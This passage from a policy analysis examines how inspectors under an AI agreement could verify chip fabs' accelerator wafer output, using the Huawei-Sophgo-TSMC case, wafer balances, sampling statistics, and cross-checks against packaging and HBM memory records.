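The accelerator share is even less certain. Patel and colleagues write that Ascend gets a "relatively low percentage" of SMIC's capacity because small phone processors make better business sense when many large dies fail. Their forecast implies that Ascend needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, which would be 44% of their capacity figure but more than the entire output reported by Nikkei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only hope for homegrown AI hardware, prioritizes Ascend AI processors* relays an earlier Reuters report that Huawei was putting Ascend ahead of Kirin at the fab that made both. Both accounts can be true, since Ascend could have priority at the fab and still need fewer wafers than Kirin.

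At the other extreme, McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that SMIC may have made few or none of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of export controls. Published views of SMIC's Ascend production in 2025 therefore range from almost nothing to 20,000 wafers a month.

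Knowing which process a wafer used might help inspectors tell accelerator wafers from phone wafers, but analysts disagree about which chips SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC uses N+3 for the Kirin 9030, a phone chip, and judged the process unsuitable for data-center AI chips because too few large dies would work. If so, inspectors could count N+3 wafers as phone wafers. But Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, reports that the compute dies of the Ascend 950, an AI accelerator, also use N+3, which would mean that SMIC's N+3 lines make both kinds of chip too.

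The number of accelerators per wafer also depends on the chip's design. Epoch AI gives the Kirin 9020 an area of 137 mm² and assumes for illustration that 70% of these dies work. The table applies the defect rate this implies to two Ascend chips, using Epoch AI's approximate die sizes and the standard formulas for dies per wafer and defects.

| Chip | Dies in each chip | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Chips per wafer |
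|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | One of 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | About 320 |
| Ascend 910C | Two of 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | About 7 |
| Ascend 950 | Two of 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | About 25 |

Switching from the 910C to the 950 would more than triple the number of accelerators with the same wafer total and accelerator share. Part of the increase would come from each 950 using less silicon.

Political decisions could also change SMIC's share. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that central and local governments have helped decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets. Patel and colleagues add that other Chinese phone brands can still buy processors made at TSMC, so China could give up many of SMIC's phone wafers without running short of phones. They expected memory to limit Ascend production well before wafers did.

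Even the boundary of a site can be unclear. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings. One fab works on advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell it. The other can import many tools because it claims to run only older processes. Their evidence shows that the bridge exists but not which wafers cross it. They infer that the two fabs share machines, which seems likely because the bridge would make sharing easy.

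If so, an estimate based on deliveries to the advanced fab alone would be too low. Tools can also arrive through other companies. The CSIS report relayed by Wccftech describes two Chinese firms that got equipment by promising to use it only for less advanced chips. Inspectors would have to treat linked buildings as one site, or count every wafer that crossed the bridge.

### Could intelligence agencies get within 5%?

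Some advocates of AI agreements expect intelligence agencies to be able to estimate a rival's total stock of AI chips to within 5%, which they argue would be enough for a basic agreement. They also argue that ordinary business records should survive because countries are unlikely to start hiding chips early. Skeptics reply that public estimates of production vary widely and that agencies may do no better.

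The estimates for Huawei's 2025 output support the skeptics. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, a US export-control official, that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. McGuire gives 300,000 to 400,000, citing sources familiar with Huawei's plans. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI estimated 800,000. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the 805,000 estimate, with a figure of 200,000 to 300,000, but this looks more like the firm's forecast of how many chips Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

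Kessler was giving the government's own assessment, so his figure is the closest thing to a public test of the agencies, though a rough one. He may have been describing what China could make by itself, while the higher figures include chips with TSMC dies. He was also defending export controls, which gave him a reason to prefer a low number, and the classified estimate may be different.

A stock estimate can be more accurate than an estimate of one year's production, because earlier chips have had time to appear in data centers and sales records. But production has grown so fast that the latest year makes up more than half of the stock. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. With 805,000 for 2025, the total is 2.8 million. Even an agency that knew the 2024 and 2025 figures exactly would need to estimate 2026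 output to within about 9% to get the total within 5%.

The agencies deserve more credit for finding hidden nuclear sites. Baker looked at four countries where international inspectors investigated undeclared nuclear facilities, and in three of them the inspectors acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. But the locations of TSMC's and SMIC's main fabs are already public. An agency would need to learn the product mix inside them, probably from production records or someone who works there. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sensibly supplements intelligence with mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking and inspections.

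How accurate the count must be also depends on the agreement. If a country had a million chips and its rival had failed to count 50,000 of them, the error would hardly matter under an agreement to stop adding more. But if the agreement cut the stock to 100,000, the country would keep 150,000, 50% more than the agreement allowed.

### What a site count can still establish

A fab's wafer total is an upper bound on the number of accelerator wafers it makes. For a small site, this bound can be enough to show compliance. If an agreement allowed a fab 50,000 accelerator wafers a month and it could finish only 30,000 wafers of any kind, inspectors would not need to know which chips the wafers carried. If the fab finished 170,000, the total would not show whether it was complying.

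The bound is more reliable in wafers than in chips, since a customer can always design a smaller accelerator. It also becomes more informative as accelerators make up a larger share of a line's wafers. With accelerators at about 48% of N3 wafers in 2026, the total is roughly twice the number of accelerator wafers. At 69% in 2027, the total would be less than one and a half times the number of accelerator wafers.

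The bound is useful in itself to a party worried about a sudden breach, because it gives the number of accelerator wafers a rival could start each month if it stopped making everything else.

Analysts could use phone sales to reduce the upper bound on current accelerator output. Market researchers estimate how many phones of each model people buy, and independent laboratories identify the processor's size and manufacturing process. Together, these show roughly how many wafers the phones required. If analysts estimated that phones took 36,400 of the 170,000 wafers each month, with an error of up to 10%, the fab must have used at least 32,800 for phones, leaving at most 137,200 for everything else.

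The subtraction works only if the phones contain chips from the wafers being counted. A phone company with a year's supply of chips in storage could keep selling phones while the fab used that company's share of the line to make accelerators.

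## Catching wafers declared in the wrong class

A wafer can be declared in the wrong class because the customer deceived the fab, the fab is deceiving the inspectors, or the two are working together with their government's support. Honest mistakes will happen too, but a fab has little reason to hide them. The three kinds of deception differ in who knows the truth and what evidence an inspector can still trust.

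| Deception | Who knows the truth | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer deceives fab | The customer and whoever receives the chips | The design file, the first working chips, products on sale |
| Fab deceives inspectors | Some fab staff, and usually the customer who gets the accelerators | The customer's records, masks, wafers |
| Fab, customer and government act together | All of them | Wafers, foreign suppliers' data, people who talk |

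When only the customer lies, the fab can help the inspectors, since it handles every wafer and holds the design file. A fab that lies has to deliver the hidden accelerators to someone, and that customer's records may contradict the declaration. A government that helps the fab lie can remove most such contradictions, for example by making a phone company's purchase records match the fab's. The closest public example is the network of fabs around Huawei, which Patel and colleagues describe as a sanctions-evading scheme with close support from the Chinese state. But the network's purpose was to obtain restricted machines, and nobody was inspecting its wafers.

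### Huawei's dies at TSMC

In the best-documented case, a customer deceived the fab. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020, after the United States tightened its export controls, according to Taiwan News. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei then gave an AI chip design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency-mining supplier Bitmain, and that Sophgo passed it to TSMC, as TechSpot reported. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

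Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own product. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the order at about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers. The deception lasted until October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die that TSMC had made. TechInsights needed a finished 910B to discover this, so the dies might have stayed hidden for much longer if Huawei had put every accelerator in guarded data centers.

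Estimates of how many dies TSMC made range from two to three million. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei had all of them (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million (heise online, *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*). Patel and colleagues estimated 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs.

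The higher figure fits the value of the order. Assuming a 7-nanometer wafer cost $10,000, the $500 million order would have bought 50,000 wafers. To yield 2.9 million dies, each wafer would have had to supply 58 usable dies out of about 80 positions, which is plausible for a mature process. Even after the teardown, outside experts badly misjudged the quantity. In October 2024, just after the discovery, Patel and colleagues wrote of only "thousands" of wafers and thought that SMIC made far more of Huawei's AI dies than TSMC did. Six months later, their research firm concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority.

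TSMC had several reasons to be suspicious. Epoch AI puts the die's area at about 665 mm², more than three quarters of the maximum a scanner can print. Few kinds of product need a die that large, and cryptocurrency-mining chips are usually small. Half a billion dollars was also a lot for a company of Sophgo's size to spend on one design. And TSMC had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban, so it could have compared the new layout with an older Huawei accelerator, although the two may not have looked much alike.

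But Sophgo sold its own AI processors, so an AI design from the company was not suspicious in itself. According to the CSIS analysis co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, fabs before 2025 relied on customers' statements and found it very hard to detect false ones. Still, TSMC could have asked Sophgo which of its products contained the die, and then bought one. Nearly three million dies should have ended up in a product that someone could find.

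After the teardown, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping 7-nanometer and more advanced chips that could be used for AI to China (Claims Journal, 2025). The department blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, and the foundry due diligence rule followed that month.

A fine for TSMC is still uncertain. US law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion in this case. The government sometimes demands the maximum. Applied Materials, a maker of chip equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments worth $126 million, according to BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau. But Seagate paid only $300 million for sending Huawei disk drives worth over $1.1 billion, and at that ratio TSMC would owe about $140 million. The House Select Committee on China still described the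 $1 billion fine as "potential" in August 2026, although Patel, Nishball and Xie had written in April 2025 as though it were settled.

In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule was no longer effective because it depended on a worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not being enforced. A new regulation took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the regulation's worldwide license requirement for certain advanced chips from designers that the government has neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says fabs now have fewer ways to show that such designers' chips are harmless.

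TSMC reportedly paused some shipments while it checked its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. An industry source quoted there expected delays to phone processors and car chips. Strict checks under an AI agreement could burden ordinary chipmakers with similar delays.

The deception may have continued after Sophgo. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have server processors and network switches made at TSMC. Their belief is much weaker evidence than a TSMC die found inside a Huawei chip.

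### A wafer balance for one month

TSMC's wafer counts may have been perfectly accurate while it was making Huawei's dies. The basic check on such counts is a wafer balance, which compares the wafers that went into the line with those that came out or are still there:

in process at the start + started = finished + scrapped + kept for engineering and tests + in process at the end

The example below is for a fab that starts 170,000 wafers a month, with each wafer spending three and a half months on the line. The 2% scrap rate and the 3% for engineering and tests are assumptions, because fabs rarely publish these figures.

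| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| In process at the start of the month | 595,000 |
| Started | 170,000 |
| **Total to account for** | **765,000** |
| Finished | 161,500 |
| Scrapped | 3,400 |
| Kept for engineering and tests | 5,100 |
| In process at the end of the month | 595,000 |
| **Total accounted for** | **765,000** |

A second account, for the storeroom, would show whether the number of blank wafers delivered equals the number started plus any change in stock. Wafers are easier to account for than the powders and liquids in a nuclear fuel plant, where every measurement has some error. Each wafer has its own identifier, so the numbers should match exactly, and even one missing wafer needs an explanation.

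A fab could still hide accelerators in several of these entries, most obviously scrap. At about 65 large dies per wafer, the 3,400 wafers declared as scrap each month have room for about 220,000 dies before defects. The fab could hide that many only if it had no real scrap, but if 1% of wafers were spoiled and it declared 2%, it could remove 1,700 good wafers a month. Inspectors could require the fab to keep scrapped wafers until someone had read their identifiers and watched a machine crush them. Weighing the fragments would be a weaker check, because the fab could use cheap blank wafers to reach the expected monthly weight of about 435 kg.

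Engineering lots are harder to judge because fabs use them to adjust recipes and try out new designs, so they can be unusual for legitimate reasons. Many of the dies work, and the 5,100 wafers in the example could carry more than 330,000 large dies. The simplest rule would count any wafer printed with an accelerator mask set as an accelerator wafer, even if the fab never intended to sell it.

The largest entry is the stock of wafers in process. A 1% error in that stock is 5,950 wafers, more than the month's scrap. Counting the stock by hand would be impractical because it fills about 23,800 carriers that keep moving between machines. A fab could remove finished wafers but keep recording their lots as in production, though those lots would grow suspiciously old. An inspector should ask to see any lot that has been on the line for six months.

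A fab could hide working accelerator dies by reporting them as defective, and the wafer balance wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't count dies. Suppose accelerators make up 48% of the wafers finished in a month, or about 77,500, and each wafer has room for 65 dies. If the fab understated the share of working dies by five percentage points, it could hide about 250,000 dies a month, which is more than all the wafers scrapped that month could hold. Fabs closely guard the share of dies that work.

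A balance can account for every wafer without verifying its class. If a fab starts 2,000 accelerator wafers under phone-class lot records, it deducts 2,000 blanks from its storeroom count and adds 2,000 wafers to its phone-class count. Three and a half months later, it records them as finished phone wafers, less the usual scrap. The overall totals balance, and so do the separate totals for phone chips and accelerators, because the wafers were mislabeled from the start.

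### How many wafers to check

Inspectors could not examine every wafer. To look for false labels, they could pick wafers at random from the phone class and test each one with the methods already described.

Suppose N wafers are declared as phone wafers and M of them are really accelerator wafers. A wafer picked at random has a chance of 1 − M/N of being honestly labelled. The chance that n picks in a row all turn out honest is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. For the inspector to have a chance p of finding at least one false wafer, this has to equal 1 − p. Solving for n gives

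n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

If 5% of the wafers are falsely declared, a 90% chance (p = 0.9) of finding at least one requires a sample of n = log(0.1)/log(0.95), or about 45 wafers. The table uses Chiam and colleagues' estimate of 437,000 N3 phone wafers in 2026, or about 36,400 a month. The last column assumes two large dies per accelerator and no defects.

| False share of phone class | False wafers per month | Samples for a 90% chance | Accelerators they could supply |
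|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,820 | 45 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 364 | 230 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 2,300 | 1,200 |

The number of samples needed depends on the share of false wafers and hardly at all on the size of the fab. For small shares, it is roughly 2.3 divided by the share, so smaller diversions cost more to detect. If each test used up a wafer worth $20,000, the 45 samples would cost $900,000 and the 2,300 would cost $46 million.

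Inspectors wouldn't need to catch cheating in the first month. If 1% of the wafers declared as phone wafers were falsely declared and inspectors checked 45 a month, they would have a 36% chance of finding at least one in the first month and about a 93% chance within six months if the cheating continued.

Inspectors should also take each sample from a different lot. All the wafers in a lot normally go through the same masks, so a second wafer from the same lot adds little. This changes the number of samples needed to detect very small diversions. The month's 36,400 phone wafers fill 1,456 lots, and 36 false wafers fill one or two of them. To have a 90% chance of finding a single false lot, inspectors would have to check about 1,310 lots. The formula gives a higher number because it allows them to pick the same wafer twice. A fab could evade lot-based sampling by slipping a few accelerator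 wafers into many phone lots, but its scanners would have to change masks partway through each of those lots, which would slow production and show up in accurate logs.

### When the sampling goes wrong

These results hold only if the list of wafers is complete, the fab can't predict which wafers will be chosen, and the check on each wafer is reliable.

If the list leaves out 1,000 accelerator wafers, inspectors could test every phone wafer on it and find nothing. They would need the wafer balance, with physical counts of lots and scrap, to discover the omission. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem on a larger scale. Baker found that an early system for checking declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

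The fab must not know in advance which wafers inspectors will choose. If it does, it can make sure those lots are declared correctly, and even thousands of samples will find nothing. If a partial leak lets the fab replace half of the false wafers before inspectors reach them, a false share of 1% is effectively 0.5%, and the inspectors need about 460 samples instead of 230. The fab should have to fix its list of lots and classes before the draw. The two sides could then each write down a secret number, reveal them together, and use the sum to pick the lots, so that neither could control the result. Inspectors would also have to seal the chosen carriers quickly.

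If a test catches only 70% of false wafers, the sample needed to detect a 1% diversion rises from 230 wafers to about 330. In a case like Sophgo's, every wafer would match a falsely registered design, so a larger sample would not help. Only examining each new design could expose the false registration.

A test can also raise false alarms. If it flags 1% of correctly declared wafers, 230 samples will produce two or three false alarms on average, about as many as the real hits if 1% of wafers are diverted. With 2,300 samples and 0.1% of wafers diverted, there would be about 23 false alarms and two or three real hits. The inspectors might stop taking alarms seriously, or the fab might lose weeks of production to investigations of correctly declared lots.

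Repeating the test on every flagged wafer would remove most false alarms if the errors were independent. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of correctly declared wafers, only about one in 10,000 would fail both. But some errors would repeat, because if technicians had made the phone chip's template from a damaged sample, every correctly declared phone wafer might fail every time. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as opening a die and counting its multiply-accumulate units.

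### How large a diversion matters

The right number of samples depends on how large a diversion worries the parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a standard called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. Chips have no comparable threshold, because more chips just allow more computing, so the parties have to set a quantity in their agreement.

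The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and a quarter of a wafer of H100-sized dies would be enough to reach that threshold. No sampling program at a large fab could reliably detect so small an amount, so inspectors would have to enforce the threshold where people use the chips.

A fab count is better suited to stopping a secret cluster large enough to compete with the leading AI developers. The largest training clusters in October 2024 had about 100,000 GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues, and clusters have grown since. At 65 dies per wafer, 100,000 H100s would need about 1,540 wafers before allowing for defects, or 0.35% of a year's phone wafers. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of these wafers, inspectors would need about 650 samples a year, or 54 a month, costing about $13 million in wafers. The fabs could afford this, since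 their phone wafers alone would sell for nearly $9 billion.

The fab would gain little by changing the timing. If it made all 1,540 wafers in one month, they would be 4% of that month's phone class, and 54 samples would again have about a 90% chance of including at least one. Spreading them across several years would lower each year's chance of catching one, but the secret cluster would then take years to build.

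An agreement that banned all new accelerators, or that left each side with few chips, would call for a smaller quantity than one that allowed ten million a year. The parties would also have to decide whether a 90% chance of discovery was enough. Even a 50% chance might deter a fab that expected to lose its license, but a government racing for a military advantage might go ahead even if discovery were more likely than that.

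### How soon inspectors would know

The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly its inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for ready-to-use plutonium and a year for material that needs much more processing. By this reasoning, accelerator wafers allow more time, because after three to four months on the line, a wafer still has to go through packaging and into a server before anyone can train a model on it.

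That delay helps only if inspectors act while the wafers are still in the fab. If they visit every three months, nearly every wafer will be on the line during a visit, but only those with complete transistor layers will be ready to test. If a wafer reaches that stage halfway through a cycle of three and a half months, inspectors have about seven weeks to test it before it leaves, so quarterly visits would miss about two wafers in five.

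Monthly visits would cover every lot that moves through the fab at the normal pace. But fabs can rush urgent lots ahead of the rest, and a cheating fab would want its misdeclared lots to leave quickly. Inspectors should therefore visit often enough to cover the fastest lots, and at unpredictable times.

The Sophgo case shows the harm in finding out late. TSMC had already made millions of dies when TechInsights took the 910B apart, and nobody could recall them. The discovery stopped new deliveries, but Huawei could go on building accelerators for more than a year from the dies it already had. Patel and colleagues say this stock sustained Huawei's accelerator production through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they expected it to last up to another nine months.

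The legal response was even slower. In August 2026, 22 months after the teardown, a fine was still only a possibility. An agreement would need a much faster first step. When a sample failed its second test, inspectors should be able to hold every lot printed with the same masks while they investigated, and release the lots within days if the fab had declared them honestly.

### What insiders and customers can add

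If a fab made a false declaration, many of its staff would have to take part or avoid noticing. Engineers load masks, check measurements and investigate defects, and any of them might see that a lot declared as phone chips had the wrong pattern. A customer who deceives the fab needs fewer accomplices there, because the staff can do their jobs honestly.

A tip is especially useful because it shrinks the list of wafers to sample from. Inspectors need about 2,300 samples for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 36 false wafers among 36,400. If an engineer reports that the false lots went through one group of scanners in a certain week, and only 500 phone wafers went through those scanners that week, about 30 samples would give the same chance. Tips can be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors should use them to choose wafers and base their conclusions on what they find in the wafers.

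An agreement could offer informants money, legal protection and a way to reach inspectors without going through their employer. These would matter most if the government was part of the deception, which is also when informing would be most dangerous. An engineer might have to leave the country with their family before talking to inspectors.

Customers' records help when the fab is lying without its customers' cooperation. If a fab declares 10,000 wafers for a phone company in a month and the company's books show that it ordered and paid for 9,000, the difference needs an explanation. Audited accounts are useful here because the company prepared them for tax offices and investors, not for chip inspectors. The accounts would have to cover the customer's unused chips as well as its sales, since a company can buy wafers long before it needs them.

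If the customer is lying, its books are much less useful as evidence. Inspectors could ask it to name the product that uses each registered design, then buy a few units in ordinary shops and open them to check for the chip. A real phone chip should appear in phones within a year or so of its first large orders. If tens of thousands of wafers had led to no product on sale, inspectors would have good reason to look for the dies.

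A government could make a phone company's books match a false declaration, but foreign sales are harder to fake because foreign customs offices and phone networks would have their own counts. A company that claimed to export 20 million phones could not easily explain why 10 million of them never arrived.

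## Checking the fab's figures against packaging and memory

If a fab falsely reports accelerator wafers as phone wafers, someone still has to turn them into accelerators, which usually takes machines and parts that phone chips don't need. After testing and sawing, most data-center accelerator dies go to CoWoS packaging, which connects them to stacks of HBM through an interposer, a thin piece of densely wired silicon. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between processor and memory.

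Accelerators and phone chips are therefore much easier to tell apart after they leave the fab. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 87% of CoWoS capacity and 90% of HBM by value, but only about 10% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer wafers. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates the wafer share at 12%. Inspectors could compare the accelerator wafers that a fab declares with the packages and memory stacks that other plants report.

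### From Blackwell wafers to memory stacks

Nvidia's Blackwell has eight stacks of HBM in addition to its two large dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Suppose a fab declares 10,000 finished Blackwell wafers, each with room for 65 dies. The number of accelerators these wafers supply depends on the yield, the share of dies or packages that work.

Epoch AI gives typical yields of 50 to 85% for dies on advanced processes and 95 to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS. Larger dies have lower yields. Blackwell uses a newer and more complex version of CoWoS, which Epoch AI models with a somewhat lower yield, but *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) suggests that the difference is now small. The table uses 95 to 99% for CoWoS.

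| Step | Low yield | Middle | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dies, working or not | 650,000 | 650,000 | 650,000 |
| Die yield | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Working dies | 325,000 | 455,000 | 552,500 |
| Packages started | 162,500 | 227,500 | 276,250 |
| HBM stacks used | 1.30 million | 1.82 million | 2.21 million |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Finished Blackwells | 154,000 | 221,000 | 273,000 |

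The number of HBM stacks depends on packages started, because a failed package normally ruins the memory attached to it.

The highest result is almost 1.8 times the lowest, and nearly all of the difference comes from die yield. If a packaging plant reported that it had started packaging 227,500 Blackwells, an inspector who knew only the published range would have to accept any declared total between about 8,200 and 14,000 wafers.

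A fab could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose it makes 10,500 Blackwell wafers, declares 500 of them as phone wafers and sends all the working dies to the usual packaging plant. At a true yield of 70%, the plant receives 477,750 dies. The fab can explain them by claiming a yield of 73.5% on the 10,000 wafers it declared as Blackwell.

To expose the lie, inspectors need to know the yield to within one or two percentage points. Repeating the electrical test on 100 randomly chosen wafers would cover 6,500 dies and give a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points if dies failed independently. But defects tend to cluster, so the real margin would be wider. The fab would also have to state what counts as a working die, since Nvidia can sell some dies with faulty sections switched off.

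Tracking individual dies would be more precise. The test machine already records which dies on each wafer passed, and many large chips carry an electronic code identifying their wafer and position. If the packaging plant read these codes, inspectors could look for dies from wafers the fab had declared as phone wafers. The fab would then have to falsify the codes as well as the yield.

### What memory records add

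SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM outside China, and their delivery records don't depend on TSMC. Suppose they deliver 2 million stacks for Blackwell, the declared packaging plants use 1.82 million, and inventories stay the same. The gap of 180,000 stacks, enough for 22,500 Blackwells at eight stacks each, could be evidence of an undeclared packaging plant even if the fab had hidden the wafers.

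A comparison of this kind has already detected a real stockpile. Epoch AI found that the four American designers accounted for only 64% of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2024, which left about $2.65 billion of memory unexplained. Chinese companies were buying memory at the time, ahead of US export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them 7 million stacks in December alone, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion by Epoch AI's calculation. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter. About $1 billion still remained unexplained. Without the reports of stockpiling, analysts could have mistaken the whole gap for an error in their model.

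Comparisons also have to allow for delays. Epoch AI assumes one to four weeks of testing and sawing before packaging begins, then about eight weeks until the accelerator is finished. While output is growing, more wafers will be finished in a given month than reach packaging that month, even if every declaration is true.

### A problem with the published N3 split

Packaging figures also raise doubts about the estimates of how N3 output divides among products. If accelerators take 48% of N3 output in 2026, they will use about 920,000 wafers, plus the N4 wafers needed for Blackwell. But Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used only 350,000 to 400,000 wafers across both node families in 2025. TSMC's CoWoS output should roughly double in 2026, to about 1.2 million wafers if monthly capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000. The number of wafers used for accelerators would therefore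 have to grow considerably faster than TSMC's packaging capacity.

Packaging at other companies and dies still waiting for packaging at the end of the year could each explain part of the gap. Newer accelerators may also use more logic silicon per package. If these don't explain the whole gap, either yields are lower than Epoch AI assumes or accelerators take less than 48% of N3. The 48% figure rests on a guess about how AI-related wafers divide, so it may well be too high.

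### Packaging outside TSMC

CoWoS capacity is also measured in wafers, but these are the interposer wafers on which a plant assembles packages. Each Blackwell interposer has space for two large dies and eight memory stacks, so about 14 fit on a wafer. The 227,500 packages in the middle case would use about 16,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with 10,000 wafers of Blackwell dies. The two kinds of wafer don't match one for one, so dividing CoWoS capacity by N3 capacity would not give the accelerator share.

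TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and the estimates vary.

| Source | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Over 106,000 in 2026; target of 227,000 in 2027 |
| TrendForce | 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026 |
| 정 | 260,000 under discussion for the end of 2028 |

Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites a *China Times* report that puts TSMC's CoWoS output at more than 130,000 wafers for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027. Chen's (2026) *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* gives a similar figure for 2027.

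TrendForce estimates that new capacity at other packaging companies will total 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. That would put between a quarter and a third of all packaging capacity outside TSMC, so inspectors could not leave it out.

Much of this outside work has so far covered only part of the process. In CoWoS, a plant first joins the dies and memory to the interposer, then mounts the result on a larger base called a substrate. Zeng (2026), an IDC analyst, says TSMC sends the Taiwanese company ASE mainly substrate work and wafer testing. If TSMC and ASE each reported the packages they handled, inspectors could count the same accelerator twice.

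That division of labor is changing. TrendForce (2026) relayed a report that ASE and its subsidiary SPIL are building lines for the interposer step too, with backing from customers such as AMD. TSMC would ship finished wafers directly to them, bypassing its own packaging plants. The American company Amkor has also done CoWoS work, including on Nvidia H200s meant for China, according to Chiam and colleagues.

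Intel's EMIB joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so there is no full interposer to count. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel is preparing a newer version, EMIB-T, for customers' larger orders in 2027. When asked, TSMC CEO Wei hinted that TSMC would help those customers if Intel ran short of capacity. Customers may therefore change packaging companies after their wafers have started, so a declaration would have to follow the dies to whichever company packages them.

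Koopmanschap and Barten argue for tracking chips partly because TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging and no alternative matches its scale or yield. TSMC is still far larger than its competitors, but inspectors could no longer cover the industry by visiting only TSMC.

### Accelerators without HBM, and other chips in advanced packages

HBM records would leave out about half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of about 1.5 million will be Ascend 950PRs, which probably use memory closer to the kind in phones and laptops. The evidence about the memory is indirect. China's HBM supply was too small for that many chips, and what appears to be a photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. If the estimate is right, analysts couldn't use either HBM deliveries or purchases of ordinary memory to work out how many 950PRs Huawei made.

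The 950PR still joins several dies in one package, so a packaging count could include it. Both checks would miss Nvidia's server card based on the RTX 5090 die, because it has ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board and no CoWoS package. Cerebras's wafer-sized chips have no HBM either. Only a count at the fab would reliably include all of these. An agreement that relied on HBM would also give chip designers another reason not to use HBM.

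Some chips with advanced packaging are not accelerators. Server CPUs now compete with accelerators for space on TSMC's packaging lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %* reports that AMD's next desktop processors will use InFO, a cheaper TSMC method that Amkor also offers under license.

For phones, the evidence is less consistent. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* says that most consumer devices don't use the same packaging as high-end AI processors, but quotes an analyst who claims that flagship phones use CoWoS "very similarly to AI chips." The analyst was probably using the term loosely, since Apple's iPhone processors use a package from the InFO family.

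Inspectors could separate most of these products by looking for HBM in the package, although a few router chips and server processors have it too. A safer method would be to record the design of every die that enters a packaging plant and look up its class in the design register.

### Dies in storage

A fab count includes a die months before it reaches a packaging plant, and some dies wait much longer than others. Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished products in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of the accelerators among them (plausibly 18 to 45%) had not yet reached packaging. Most of those would normally get there within weeks, but dies can be stored for years if kept clean and dry.

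Huawei's TSMC dies are the best-known example of a long delay between fabrication and packaging. A year after TSMC stopped shipping them, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and older HBM in several Ascend 910Cs. Any of these dies that Huawei packages in 2026 will have been in storage for more than a year.

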